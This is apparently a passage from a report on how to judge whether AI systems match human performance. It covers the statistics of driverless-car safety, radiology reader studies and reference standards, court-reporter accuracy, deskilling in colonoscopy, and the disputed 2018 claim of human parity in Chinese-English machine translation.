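For driving, the outcome that matters most is also one of the rarest. Suppose a fleet has driven *m* miles without a death, and people drive with a rate of λ deaths per mile. If deaths happen independently and at a constant rate, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a probability of *e*^(−λ*m*) of getting through *m* miles without one. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, this probability must be no more than 5%:

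*e*^(−λ*m*) = 0.05, so *m* = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3/λ

If an event never occurs in *n* trials, the 95% interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the "rule of three". *Missing data as data* gives the rule in this form and credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about their research at RAND, they used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 2.996, the more exact value of −ln(0.05), by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives their figure of about 275 million miles. They used the binomial distribution, which treats each mile as a separate trial, but the two methods give the same result when the risk per mile is this small.

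The current figure is almost the same. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the American rate for 2025 at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives a requirement of 272 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million miles. However, the rate tends to be lower from January to June. In the first half of 2025 it was 1.05, compared with 1.10 for the full year. As human driving gets safer, it takes more miles to show that a machine is as safe.

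The test is strict enough that a fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of covering 272 million miles without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance. One death does not prove the fleet is worse, but it raises the distance needed to about 431 million miles. Both distances use the average American driver as the baseline. If careful drivers had half the average death rate, showing that a fleet matches them would take 545 million miles without a death.

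By the same formula, a manufacturer relying on driving alone would need about 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate the European Union's indicative figure of one death per ten million hours. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would take about five and a half years to accumulate those hours.

The calculation also assumes that the vehicles and their surroundings stay the same. Miles driven on quiet, sunny roads are weak evidence of safety on city streets in winter, and miles driven before a major software update may no longer count. Counting more common events reduces the distance required, so an event 100 times as frequent as a death needs a hundredth of the miles. However, a fleet with fewer minor collisions does not necessarily have fewer deadly ones.

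### Readers and cases

Medical imaging studies have two sources of chance variation, the cases and the people who read them. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* shows how much readers can differ. Its 26 radiologists had all recently passed the real examination, but the weakest passed only one of ten mock examinations and the strongest passed nine. A study with two or three radiologists could easily have drawn an unusually good or bad group.

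The usual remedy is a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several people read many cases, often the same ones. Ten radiologists who each read 200 cancers produce 2,000 readings, but these contain much less information than readings of 2,000 different cancers by 2,000 different people. A faint tumour is hard for all ten readers, and a careless reader is careless on many cases. In a simplified model, the variance of the radiologists' average score is

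σ²ᵣ/*R* + σ²꜀/*C* + σ²ₑ/(*R* × *C*)

where *R* is the number of readers and *C* the number of cases. The three variances on top come from differences between readers, differences between cases, and everything else. Suppose that the average sensitivity is 87%, that individual readers' sensitivities have a standard deviation of five points, and that half of all the variation comes from how hard each cancer is to see. The 95% interval is then about 4.6 points either side of the average. An analyst who treated the 2,000 readings as independent would report 1.5 points. Adding cases does not solve the problem, because with only ten readers the interval would stay at about 3.1 points either side even if they read a limitless supply of cancers.

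*Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a study of commercial software for animal X-rays, criticises the study for treating more than 16,000 findings as independent, even though its 11 radiologists read many of the same 50 cases. This probably overstated the statistical significance of the results. The same error can carry over into meta-analyses. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which combines studies of software that helps radiologists find lung nodules, warns that its own intervals are likely too narrow because none of those studies had published the paired results for each reader and case.

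The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US medical regulator on software that marks possible abnormalities for clinicians, recommends confidence intervals that account for variation between readers and between cases and, where appropriate, for uncertainty in the reference standard. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* quotes advice from Hillis and Schartz to use at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are meant to apply to other readers and cases. Four is a low minimum given how widely the examination candidates differed.

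### When people supply the right answers

Even a large and careful study can give wrong results if its reference standard is wrong. In the earlier chest X-ray example, only 80 of the 90 films that the panel called diseased showed real tumours, and the panel missed 20 other films that did. Measured against that panel, even a perfect program would have a sensitivity of only 89%, while a program that copied the panel exactly would score 100%.

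Human labels can therefore make a machine look better or worse than it is. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth, gives a formula for one scenario:

true sensitivity = *Se*ₐ × *Se*ₕ + (1 − *Sp*ₐ) × (1 − *Se*ₕ)

*Se*ₐ and *Sp*ₐ are the software's sensitivity and specificity measured against the human labels, and *Se*ₕ is the sensitivity of the human who made them. Suppose the software's measured sensitivity is 95% and its specificity 90%, and the human finds 80% of real disease. The first term covers cases that both detected, 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The second covers cases that the human missed and the software flagged at its false-alarm rate, 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02. The software's true sensitivity is the sum, 78%, not the measured 95%. The formula is accurate only if the software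 flags the cases the human missed at that same false-alarm rate. Its true sensitivity is higher if it flags them more often, and lower if it tends to miss the same cases as the human.

Errors in the other direction turned up in a national screening programme for diabetic eye disease. *Impact of Gold-Standard Label Errors on Evaluating Performance of Deep Learning Models* found that software performed much worse in the programme than in laboratory tests, and that checking and correcting the human labels removed much of the gap.

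A comparison between software and human reviewers is especially unfair when the reviewers also help set the reference. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* tested software that looks for prolonged seizures in recordings of brain activity, using the reviewers' majority opinion as the truth. One reviewer and the software each had a sensitivity of 87.5%. When the researchers removed that reviewer's vote from the majority, the reviewer's sensitivity fell to 75% and the software's rose to 100%. The full group's majority had identified only eight cases, and the majority without that reviewer only four, so the change does not prove the software superior, but it does show that counting a reviewer's own vote can affect how the software compares with that reviewer.

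An independent test, such as a biopsy or a more detailed scan, avoids this circularity, but some patients may not have had one. Doctors rarely biopsy people whose scans look healthy, so cancers that both the human and the machine missed can go uncounted.

### Equal averages and repeated errors

Two readers with the same average accuracy can miss cancers in different patients. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cancers, 200 are in women with dense breast tissue, which makes tumours harder to see.

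| | Radiologists | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Dense tissue | 166 of 200 (83%) | 134 of 200 (67%) |
| Other tissue | 704 of 800 (88%) | 736 of 800 (92%) |
| All cancers | 870 of 1,000 (87%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |

The program matches the radiologists overall but misses almost twice as many cancers in dense tissue. A smaller study might not reveal this, because with 40 dense-tissue cancers in each of two separate samples, the same 16-point gap would have a confidence interval from about −35 to +3, and the researchers could report no significant difference for that group either. In its guidance, the FDA recommends including enough cases from important groups to produce estimates and confidence intervals for each, but it does not expect a study large enough to prove a result for every group unless the developer makes a specific claim about that group.

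A faulty reference standard can completely hide a program's errors. If doctors have long underdiagnosed a disease in one group, a program trained on their diagnoses may miss the same cases and still score well when tested against those diagnoses. *TRIAGE* (2026), a review of how to evaluate clinical AI, describes this risk.

Errors also differ in how they cluster. Suppose 1,000 women have an unusual kind of tumour, and different radiologists, each with a 13% chance of missing it, read their scans independently. About 130 women would get a wrong all-clear, and the number would rarely fall outside 110 to 150. Now suppose one program reads all the scans and, because it processes the tumours in the same way, either finds every one or misses every one. If it has a 13% chance of missing them all, the expected number of misses is still 130, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

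A second check also helps less when errors cluster. If two radiologists each miss 13% of cancers and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1.7%. A program that misses 13% would normally miss the same cancers on a second run, so the figure would stay at 13%. Real radiologists fall in between, because they have similar training and find the same tumours difficult. A different program may not be independent of the first either, if both learned from similar images.

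When every copy of a program makes the same error, a developer who finds it can correct it in all of them, which is much faster than retraining a thousand radiologists. But an update can also introduce a new error into every copy at once, and the study that established parity tested the old version.

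## Which humans are counted and how well they perform

The examples so far have assumed that radiologists have a fixed sensitivity of 87%. In a real study, the human score depends on who took part, what they saw and how long they had, and researchers often leave these details out. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks, or standard tests, for AI models that answer questions about images. Forty-nine of the reports gave a human baseline, but only one stated a time limit and only one stated the screen resolution. Someone who glances at a small image will miss details they would find by zooming in for a minute. For most of these baselines, readers therefore can't tell whether people did badly because the task was hard or because they had little time.

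In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed the human baselines used in AI evaluations and proposed a reporting checklist. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, lists faults the review documented: samples that were small or made up of people who were easy to recruit, people and models answering different questions, and scores with no estimate of uncertainty. To address the mismatch in questions, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers report any differences between the human test and the model's. It also recommends that developers without a human baseline explain why.

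Testing people and programs under the same conditions, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends, can make people look worse than they are at work. If a program cannot use a patient's earlier scans, the radiologists in such a study cannot use them either. The result shows who reads a single scan better, but the hospital needs to know how the program compares with radiologists who have the whole file.

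Romero and colleagues propose using everyone alive as the baseline. They take questions from school and reasoning tests that have known human results, and ask a language model to estimate what share of the world's population, *p*, would answer each one correctly. They then convert that share into a difficulty level:

*L* = −log_B(*p*)

If the base *B* is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. This scale would make "human level" mean the same thing on different tests, although the baseline would rest partly on an AI model's estimates about people. The scale would not help much with licensed professions. Hardly anyone can read a mammogram, so a program could do it far better than most of the world's population and still be worse than every radiologist.

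### Court reporters and the 95% certificate

American court reporters take down testimony word for word, and their transcript becomes the official record. *Testifying While Black* (Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues, 2019) reports that certifying organisations require either 95% or 98% accuracy but do not test reporters on nonstandard dialects. The researchers tested 27 working reporters in Philadelphia, a third of the city's official pool, on African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar.

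Jones and Kalbfeld describe the experiment in a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Testifying While Black*. Nine native speakers recorded 83 sentences taken from real speech. The reporters heard each sentence twice and then had ten seconds of silence to transcribe and paraphrase it. On average, they got 82.9% of the words right and 59.5% of the sentences entirely right, and none of the 27 reached 95%. In 31% of cases, their errors changed who did something, what they did, or when or where they did it. They paraphrased only a third of the sentences correctly.

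The two averages also imply that the reporters' errors were concentrated in sentences they misunderstood. If each word had an independent 82.9% chance of being right, only about 27% of seven-word sentences would be perfect, and the reporters did much better than that. In one example from The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Are Philly court reporters accurate with black dialect?* (2019), a speaker said that a police officer's partner "been got transferred", meaning the transfer happened a good while ago. The reporter heard "been" as a name and wrote that a partner called Ben had been transferred.

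Court reporters' associations objected to the study in a letter published by the national association (NCRA 2019). They pointed out that reporters in court can interrupt a witness to ask what was said, and that paraphrasing is not part of their job. The test sentences also lacked conversational context, and the researchers chose them for dialect features that are probably less frequent in ordinary testimony. However, the reporters tested said the audio was better than they were used to in court, and many said they felt discouraged from asking for clarification. The study therefore does not give an error rate for real hearings, but it is good evidence that certification does not guarantee accuracy on speech that the certification test leaves out.

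Software that transcribed 88% of these words correctly would be more accurate than the average reporter in the study but still fall seven points short of the certified standard. Even if it matched human reporters, speakers of Black English could remain worse off than other witnesses. In *Evidence and Assessing Verbatim Transcription Quality of Black English*, Walker (2026) compared private transcription services and found that both human and AI services made more mistakes on Black English than on Standard American English.

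### Radiologists in the clinic and in studies

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, an American research network, links mammography records to cancer registries, so it can count the cancers that radiologists missed as well as those they found. *National Performance Benchmarks for Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Onega, Kerlikowske and Lee, 2023) used its records of 458,175 examinations from 2011 to 2018 to measure how well radiologists read tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a three-dimensional image. Overall sensitivity was 87.4% and specificity 92.2%, but performance varied among radiologists.

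| | Lowest quarter below | Median | Highest quarter above | Range experts consider acceptable | Radiologists in that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 83.3% | 89.2% | 92.9% | Above 75% | 91.8% |
| Specificity | 90.5% | 92.4% | 93.9% | 88% to 95% | 74.0% |

About a third of the radiologists were in the acceptable range on every measure the researchers checked, including how many women they called back and how many cancers they found. The figures in the table come from 73 of the 525 radiologists in the dataset, because the researchers left out anyone with fewer than 1,000 tomosynthesis readings or ten detected cancers. They acknowledge that radiologists who read fewer scans may not perform as well. A program that fell short of the median in the table might therefore still match a typical radiologist at a small clinic.

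Some of the spread in sensitivity is probably due to chance. The dataset contained 3,018 cancers, so the 73 radiologists averaged at most about 41 each. If all of them had a true sensitivity of 87% and read 40 cancers, chance would spread the middle half of their scores over about seven points, compared with the 9.6 points in the table. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* explains that the rarity of cancer makes an individual doctor's figures imprecise, especially at low volumes. Chance accounts for less of the spread in specificity, because each radiologist read at least 1,000 examinations, nearly all of healthy women. It would spread the middle half of those scores over about one point, and the actual spread was 3.4.

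Giving everyone the same cases removes differences in case difficulty. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, about 30 of them from women with cancer. Their sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97% and their specificity from 34% to 85%. The spread in specificity is far too wide to be chance, so some radiologists flagged scans much more readily than others. The 21 who read mammograms routinely had an average specificity of 66%, compared with 56% for the seven who did not, while the two groups had almost the same sensitivity. A developer could therefore make a program look better at clearing healthy women by comparing it with radiologists from other specialties.

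The average specificity in that study was 64%, far below the 92% in American clinics. The equipment and patients differed, but the test itself may also have changed how the radiologists read the scans. Their mistakes could not harm a patient, and about 15% of the women in the test set had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% in ordinary screening. A radiologist who expects many cancers may flag more scans.

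*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) compared radiologists' performance in the clinic with their performance in a laboratory study. Nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with others they had not. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic, and had differed less from one another there. The group was small, but each radiologist served as their own comparison, which makes the result more convincing. A program that ties with radiologists in a study could therefore be worse than those same radiologists at work.

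### What average driving includes

Human drivers aren't scored on a test set, so the human baseline usually comes from crash records, which include the worst drivers. According to NHTSA, about 30% of the roughly 41,000 people killed on American roads in 2023 died in crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08%. Speeding played a part in about 29% of deaths, and distraction in about 8% of deaths and about 13% of injury crashes. The distraction figures are probably too low, because police often have only the driver's word for it. In Great Britain, the Department for Transport estimates that drink-driving accounts for about one in six road deaths, so "average" driving also differs from country to country.

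The American shares overlap, since a drunk driver may also be speeding. At least 30% of deaths therefore involved one of the three behaviours, and at most 67%. To work out how much safer the remaining drivers are, it is also necessary to know how much of the driving the excluded group does:

rate for the remaining drivers ÷ average rate = (1 − *s*) / (1 − *m*)

Here *s* is the excluded group's share of deaths and *m* is its share of miles. If drunk drivers account for 30% of deaths and a plausible 1% of miles, the death rate for everyone else is 0.70/0.99, or about 71% of the average. A fleet that only matched the average would have about 41% more deaths per mile than sober drivers. Under the zero-deaths test from the previous section, a fleet would need to drive about 385 million miles to show parity with sober drivers, compared with 272 million for parity with the average.

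Speeding is harder to remove from the baseline because so many people do it. If speeding drivers covered 29% of all miles and accounted for 29% of deaths, excluding them would not change the death rate. The British draft's baseline includes only unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding drivers, but nobody records how many miles the excluded drivers cover. If they covered only a few per cent of all miles, the careful driver's death rate would be between about a third and 70% of the average. The formula also simplifies by attributing every death in a crash involving a drunk driver to that driver. Some of those crashes would have happened anyway, and many also involve sober drivers, sometimes as victims.

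### How the baseline moves

Human performance can improve while developers are still trying to match it. Between 2007 and 2013, radiologists in the American consortium had a specificity of 88.9% with ordinary digital mammograms. Their later specificity with tomosynthesis was 92.2%, which reduced false alarms from 111 to 78 per 1,000 healthy women, while sensitivity hardly changed. The patients in the two periods may have differed, so the new scans may not explain the whole improvement. Christoph Lee, who led the study, said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023) that developers of AI tools would have to revise their performance goals because radiologists had improved.

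Human performance can also fall, and the machine may be the cause. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The standard measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the study covered four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022. The centres began using AI detection software routinely in late 2021, and after that they randomly assigned examinations to go ahead with or without it.

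The researchers compared 795 examinations from before the software was introduced with 648 unaided ones from afterwards. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. A machine with a constant detection rate of 25% would have performed worse than these doctors before the software was introduced and better than them a few months later.

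Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result was a surprise and suggested that doctors had come to rely too much on the software. A comment published alongside the study, quoted in Healthcare in Europe (2025), called it the first real-world clinical evidence of "deskilling". The study's design does not firmly establish the software as the cause, because the random assignment began only after the software arrived. It cannot separate the software's effect from anything else that changed between the two periods, such as the doctors' workload. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the findings. The study also covered only a few months, and doctors who kept switching between aided and unaided examinations may have become less attentive without losing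 any skill.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes the results as a "reassuring signal" about software-assisted colonoscopy. Whether AI weakens doctors' unaided detection is still unsettled, but the possibility is serious enough that a regulator should use human results from before the software arrived, or from clinics without it. Otherwise a program could pass a parity test partly because it had weakened the skills of the doctors it was compared with.

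### Four baselines

A parity rule could compare a machine with the average practitioner, the minimum a certificate requires, the best expert available, or the team or process now doing the work. The evidence above shows how much these standards can differ.

| Baseline | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average practitioner | Philadelphia reporters on African American English | 82.9% of words |
| Certified minimum | The usual certification test for court reporters | 95% of words |
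| Best expert | The most accurate of the 27 Philadelphia reporters | Below 95% of words |
| Process in use | Two Danish radiologists reading each mammogram and agreeing on a result | 72.0% of cancers |

The average is the easiest to measure and gives a reasonable estimate of what happens when a machine replaces many different people working alone. The certified minimum looks more objective but applies only to the material on the certification test, which is why it is higher than the best expert's score in the table.

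A best-expert baseline suits a claim that a machine surpasses human ability. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and the University of Oxford. It paid them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. This baseline is strict, because a machine that gets one attempt and is exactly as good as each of two experts would beat the better of their attempts only one time in three. A hospital or court that employs ordinary practitioners would reject useful machines if it insisted on this standard.

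A machine replaces the process in use, which can be better than any of the people in it. *Screening mammography*, a study of 54,808 examinations in the Copenhagen region, recorded 578 cancers. The first readers found 379 of them (65.6%) and the second readers found 356 (61.6%), but combining the two readings by consensus brought the total to 416. These percentages are lower than the American ones, probably in part because Danish women are screened every two years, which gives missed cancers more time to appear.

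A program that performed exactly like the first readers could be described as at parity with a radiologist, but if it replaced the whole process, it would miss 37 more cancers and raise 272 more false alarms. The same program might be an adequate replacement in an American clinic where one radiologist reads each scan. If it replaced only one of the two Danish readers, the result would depend on whether the remaining reader caught the cancers it missed, which the program's own score doesn't measure.

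A driverless car replaces whoever would otherwise have driven the trip. A driverless taxi that takes customers home from bars at 2 a.m. may replace some drunk drivers, so it could save lives even if it drove no better than the average person. One that replaces experienced taxi drivers has to drive much better than that to save lives. British law deliberately sets its standard by the careful driver rather than by the drivers being replaced. In a court with no reporter available, transcription software may replace a typist working from a recording, and neither can interrupt a witness.

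The existing process increasingly includes AI. Where doctors already work with detection software, a fully automatic system would replace both the doctor and the software, so unaided doctors would be the wrong comparison. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should focus less on contests between people and machines and more on how well the two perform as a team. They would keep standalone tests, which they consider essential for self-driving cars, and use them to screen systems cheaply. Tests with human participants are slower and more expensive, so they would reserve these mainly for systems approaching deployment, which is also when a regulator has to decide whether a machine can replace the people.

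## Translation: blinded ratings

Most sentences have several correct translations, so researchers who compare translators have no answer key like the biopsy results in a cancer study. Instead, they usually ask people to rate translations without telling them which ones came from a machine. The result can depend on who the raters are, how much of the text they see and how good the human translations are. The best-documented example is Microsoft's 2018 claim of human parity. The company released its data, so other researchers could repeat the comparison with some of these conditions changed.

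### Microsoft's claim

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that Microsoft's system had matched professional translators. Under their definition, a machine reaches parity if its quality scores on a test set do not differ significantly from those of the human translations. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal. They said the result might not carry over to other languages or kinds of text.

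The test set was 2,001 news sentences from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual contest between translation systems. For the human baseline, Microsoft ordered new translations from a vendor and told the translators not to use online translation engines. The raters were bilingual crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. The researchers mixed in deliberately damaged translations to catch careless raters, and adjusted the scores for how strict each rater was.

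The best system averaged 69.0 and the new human translations 68.5, a difference that was not significant. The system clearly beat the human translations that WMT had originally supplied, which averaged 62.1.

These averages pool three rounds of rating, with at least 1,827 ratings for each set of translations, but all three rounds used the same sentences. Microsoft also tested three other samples of sentences, and in each the human translations scored higher than the same system, by 0.7, 2.1 and 1.4 points. None of these differences was significant, but each sample had only a little over 600 ratings per set of translations. That all three favored the human translations suggests a small human advantage that no single sample was large enough to confirm. Hassan and colleagues did not pool the samples because doing so might have distorted the adjustment for strict and lenient raters.

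### Whole articles instead of single sentences

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, showed Microsoft's human and machine translations to professional translators with at least three years' experience. The study used only articles originally written in Chinese. Some translators saw the Chinese text and chose the version that conveyed its meaning better. Others saw only the two English versions and chose the better English. Both groups judged single sentences in random order as well as whole articles.

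| Question | Text shown | Chose machine | Tie | Chose human | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Sentence | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% | No |
| Accuracy | Article | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% | Yes |
| Fluency | Sentence | 31.7% | 17.3% | 51.0% | Yes |
| Fluency | Article | 22.0% | 28.5% | 49.5% | Yes |

The researchers used a sign test, which ignores ties and calculates how often a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. When raters compared the accuracy of single sentences, they favoured the human translation in 86 of 189 choices, and a coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time. For whole articles, they favoured it in 104 of 178 choices, and the corresponding figure was about 3%.

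Professional raters therefore did not overturn Microsoft's result on accuracy unless they could read whole articles, in which case they preferred the human translations. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep its wording consistent. In one article about an app, the human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of these names has little reason to object to it.

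The accuracy result is less certain than the sign test suggests, because the test treats all ratings as independent even though more than one translator rated each article. This problem is less likely to change the fluency result, since 99 of 143 choices on whole articles favoured the human version.

### Texts that began in English

About half of the 2,001 "Chinese" sentences were originally written in English. WMT had paid for their translation into Chinese, and Microsoft's system was translating them back. Translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that the vocabulary of the test set's original Chinese was 13% more varied than that of its translated Chinese.

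Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked Microsoft's human translation, Microsoft's machine translation and the output of Google Translate. They went through each article in order and could see the sentences before and after the current one. The rankings were then converted into scores that rise the more often a translation beats the others.

| Sentences | Raters | Human | Microsoft's system | Significant? |
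|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originally English | All | 0.77 | 1.06 | No |
| Originally Chinese | All | 1.94 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese | Professional translators | 2.25 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Originally Chinese | Non-translators | 1.32 | 0.94 | No |

Because this experiment differed from Microsoft's in its raters, scoring method and context, Toral and colleagues also reanalysed the ratings from Microsoft's crowd workers to isolate the effect of the original language. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations scored about 5 points higher out of 100. The difference fell just short of significance in a model of all the ratings (p = 0.06) and was significant in a model of those sentences alone. On sentences originally written in English, the difference disappeared. So even with Microsoft's raters and no context, the human translations were probably better on sentences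 originally written in Chinese, and including the English half of the test set had obscured this.

The evidence about expertise is more limited, because it comes from only two professionals and three other people. The professionals saw a clearer difference between the human and machine translations. They also agreed with each other more, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.13 for the others. Even 0.25 is low, so a comparison with only a few raters can easily favor either side.

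### How good were the human translators?

Microsoft described the instructions it gave the vendor that supplied its human translations, but not the translators' qualifications. Native speakers who read samples for Toral and colleagues found grammatical errors, omissions and mistranslations. One English headline in the test set was "An open, industrial loft in DTLA gets a cozy makeover", where DTLA is downtown Los Angeles. The headline had been translated into Chinese, and Microsoft's human translation back into English read "A comfortable makeover was provided to the open factory building design of DTLA". Both professional raters preferred the machine's version. The researchers suspected that the translator was inexperienced or had lightly corrected machine output, but they could not confirm either.

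Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, tested how much the choice of human translation matters. They bought a second translation of the Chinese articles from a different vendor, whose service included a check by a native English speaker. Professional raters who read whole articles preferred the English of this translation to the machine's by 61% to 18%. On accuracy they preferred it by 50% to 41%, which was not a significant difference. If Microsoft had used this vendor, its claim of parity in accuracy would have held even when professional raters read whole articles.

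A bilingual member of the team then looked for errors in 150 sentences without knowing who or what had translated them.

| Sentences with | First human translation | Second human translation | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one error | 81 | 103 | 118 |
| Missing meaning | 22 | 62 | 34 |
| An incorrect word | 51 | 52 | 85 |
| Words in the wrong order | 1 | 4 | 17 |

The second translation left out meaning far more often than the machine translation did, probably because editing for smooth English had removed content. Even the better human translation had an error in more than half of its sentences.

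Error counts also depend heavily on who counts them. Microsoft's researchers had examined 500 sentences from the same system using nearly the same categories, and their figures imply that at most 26% contained an error. In the later count, 79% did. Part of the gap may come from the later sample, which contained only text originally written in Chinese and which the reviewer read in context. But a gap that large suggests the two teams also had different ideas of what counts as an error.

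### The "super-human" result of 2019

For its 2019 contest, WMT used only texts in their original language and showed raters the sentences of each document in order. The raters were still crowd workers and machine-translation researchers, and they still saw one sentence at a time. From English into German, Facebook's system scored significantly higher than the human translation, a result that became known as "super-human" performance. Facebook's system also tied with the human translation from English into Russian, and several systems tied with the human translation from German into English.

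In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*, Toral (2020) retested Facebook's system in all three directions, with about 300 sentences in each. The 14 raters, eight of them translators, could consult the whole source document and compared the translations side by side. The table shows the translators' choices, excluding ties.

| Direction | Chose human | Significant? |
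|---|---|---|
| English to German | 222 of 432 (51%) | No |
| English to Russian | 499 of 905 (55%) | Yes |
| German to English, WMT's reference translation | 255 of 529 (48%) | No |
| German to English, second human translation | 325 of 544 (60%) | Yes |

From German into English, the machine tied with one professional translation and lost to another. WMT's raters had scored the machine's translation and the better human one against a reference translation, instead of comparing the two directly. The reference's wording was closer to the machine's, so the raters may have marked the better human translation down for being different from the reference.

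Toral concluded that the parity claim held for English to German but the super-human claim did not. However, even if the 432 choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 56%. That range includes the 55% that led Toral to reject parity for Russian, in a test with twice as many choices.

The one non-translator who judged German to English preferred the machine translation to both human versions, choosing it over the better human version by 66% to 19%. Since most users of machine translation are not translators, Toral asked whether parity as judged by them should count. That standard might be enough for hotel reviews, but it is a poor one for medical instructions, because a mistake can harm a patient who cannot spot it.

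### Scoring by marking errors

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) replaced the overall rating with a list of errors. In its version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator highlights each error in a segment, usually a sentence, and labels its type and severity. Each error adds points, so a lower score is better.

| Error | Points |
|---|---|
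| Segment too garbled to mark | 25 |
| Major error, such as a changed meaning | 5 |
| Minor error, such as an awkward phrase | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |

Raters mark at most five errors per segment, and the final score is the average across segments and raters. Suppose two people translate a three-sentence notice to tenants. The first writes that tenants "must" appeal where the original says they "may", and also misplaces a comma. These errors total 5.1 points, or 1.7 per sentence. The second gets every fact right but writes two awkward phrases in each sentence, for a total of 6 points, or 2.0 per sentence. The first translation gets the lower, and therefore better, score, even though its error could mislead a tenant.

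The MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error. With that weight, the first translation would score about 3.4 per sentence and lose. Freitag and colleagues chose 5 points because that weight best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. That is a sensible reason for a contest, but a regulator would want the weights to reflect the harm errors cause.

The researchers applied the method to ten sets of translations from WMT 2020 in each of two directions, including human translations that the raters could not identify as human. Six professional translators rated each direction and saw whole documents. From English into German, the three human versions scored 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41, and the best machine scored 2.02. From Chinese into English, the two human versions scored 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine scored 5.03.

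WMT's own raters had ranked the same translations very differently. For Chinese to English, they rated only one human translation and ranked it last. For English to German, their lowest-ranked translation was a paraphrase that linguists had worded as differently as possible from an existing translation. The professionals ranked this paraphrase above every machine translation.

Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a different group of professionals score the translations on the same 0 to 6 scale, which let them separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the method. From Chinese into English, the crowd workers ranked a machine first and one of the human versions seventh, while the professionals ranked both human versions highest. Expertise alone therefore changed the ranking, and marking errors then made the human lead clearer. Crowd workers seem to favour literal translations,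 which are easier to check. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found the same tendency in a test of German-English translations.

The experts also differed in strictness. For translations from Chinese into English, the strictest gave 26% more penalty points than average and the most lenient gave 29% fewer. This had little effect on the comparison, because each rater marked all ten versions of the same documents.

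### Human translations fall behind

Machine translation is no longer far from human parity in the language pairs WMT tests, although Freitag and colleagues could still describe it that way in 2021. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compiles how human translations ranked in WMT contests that used MQM scoring.

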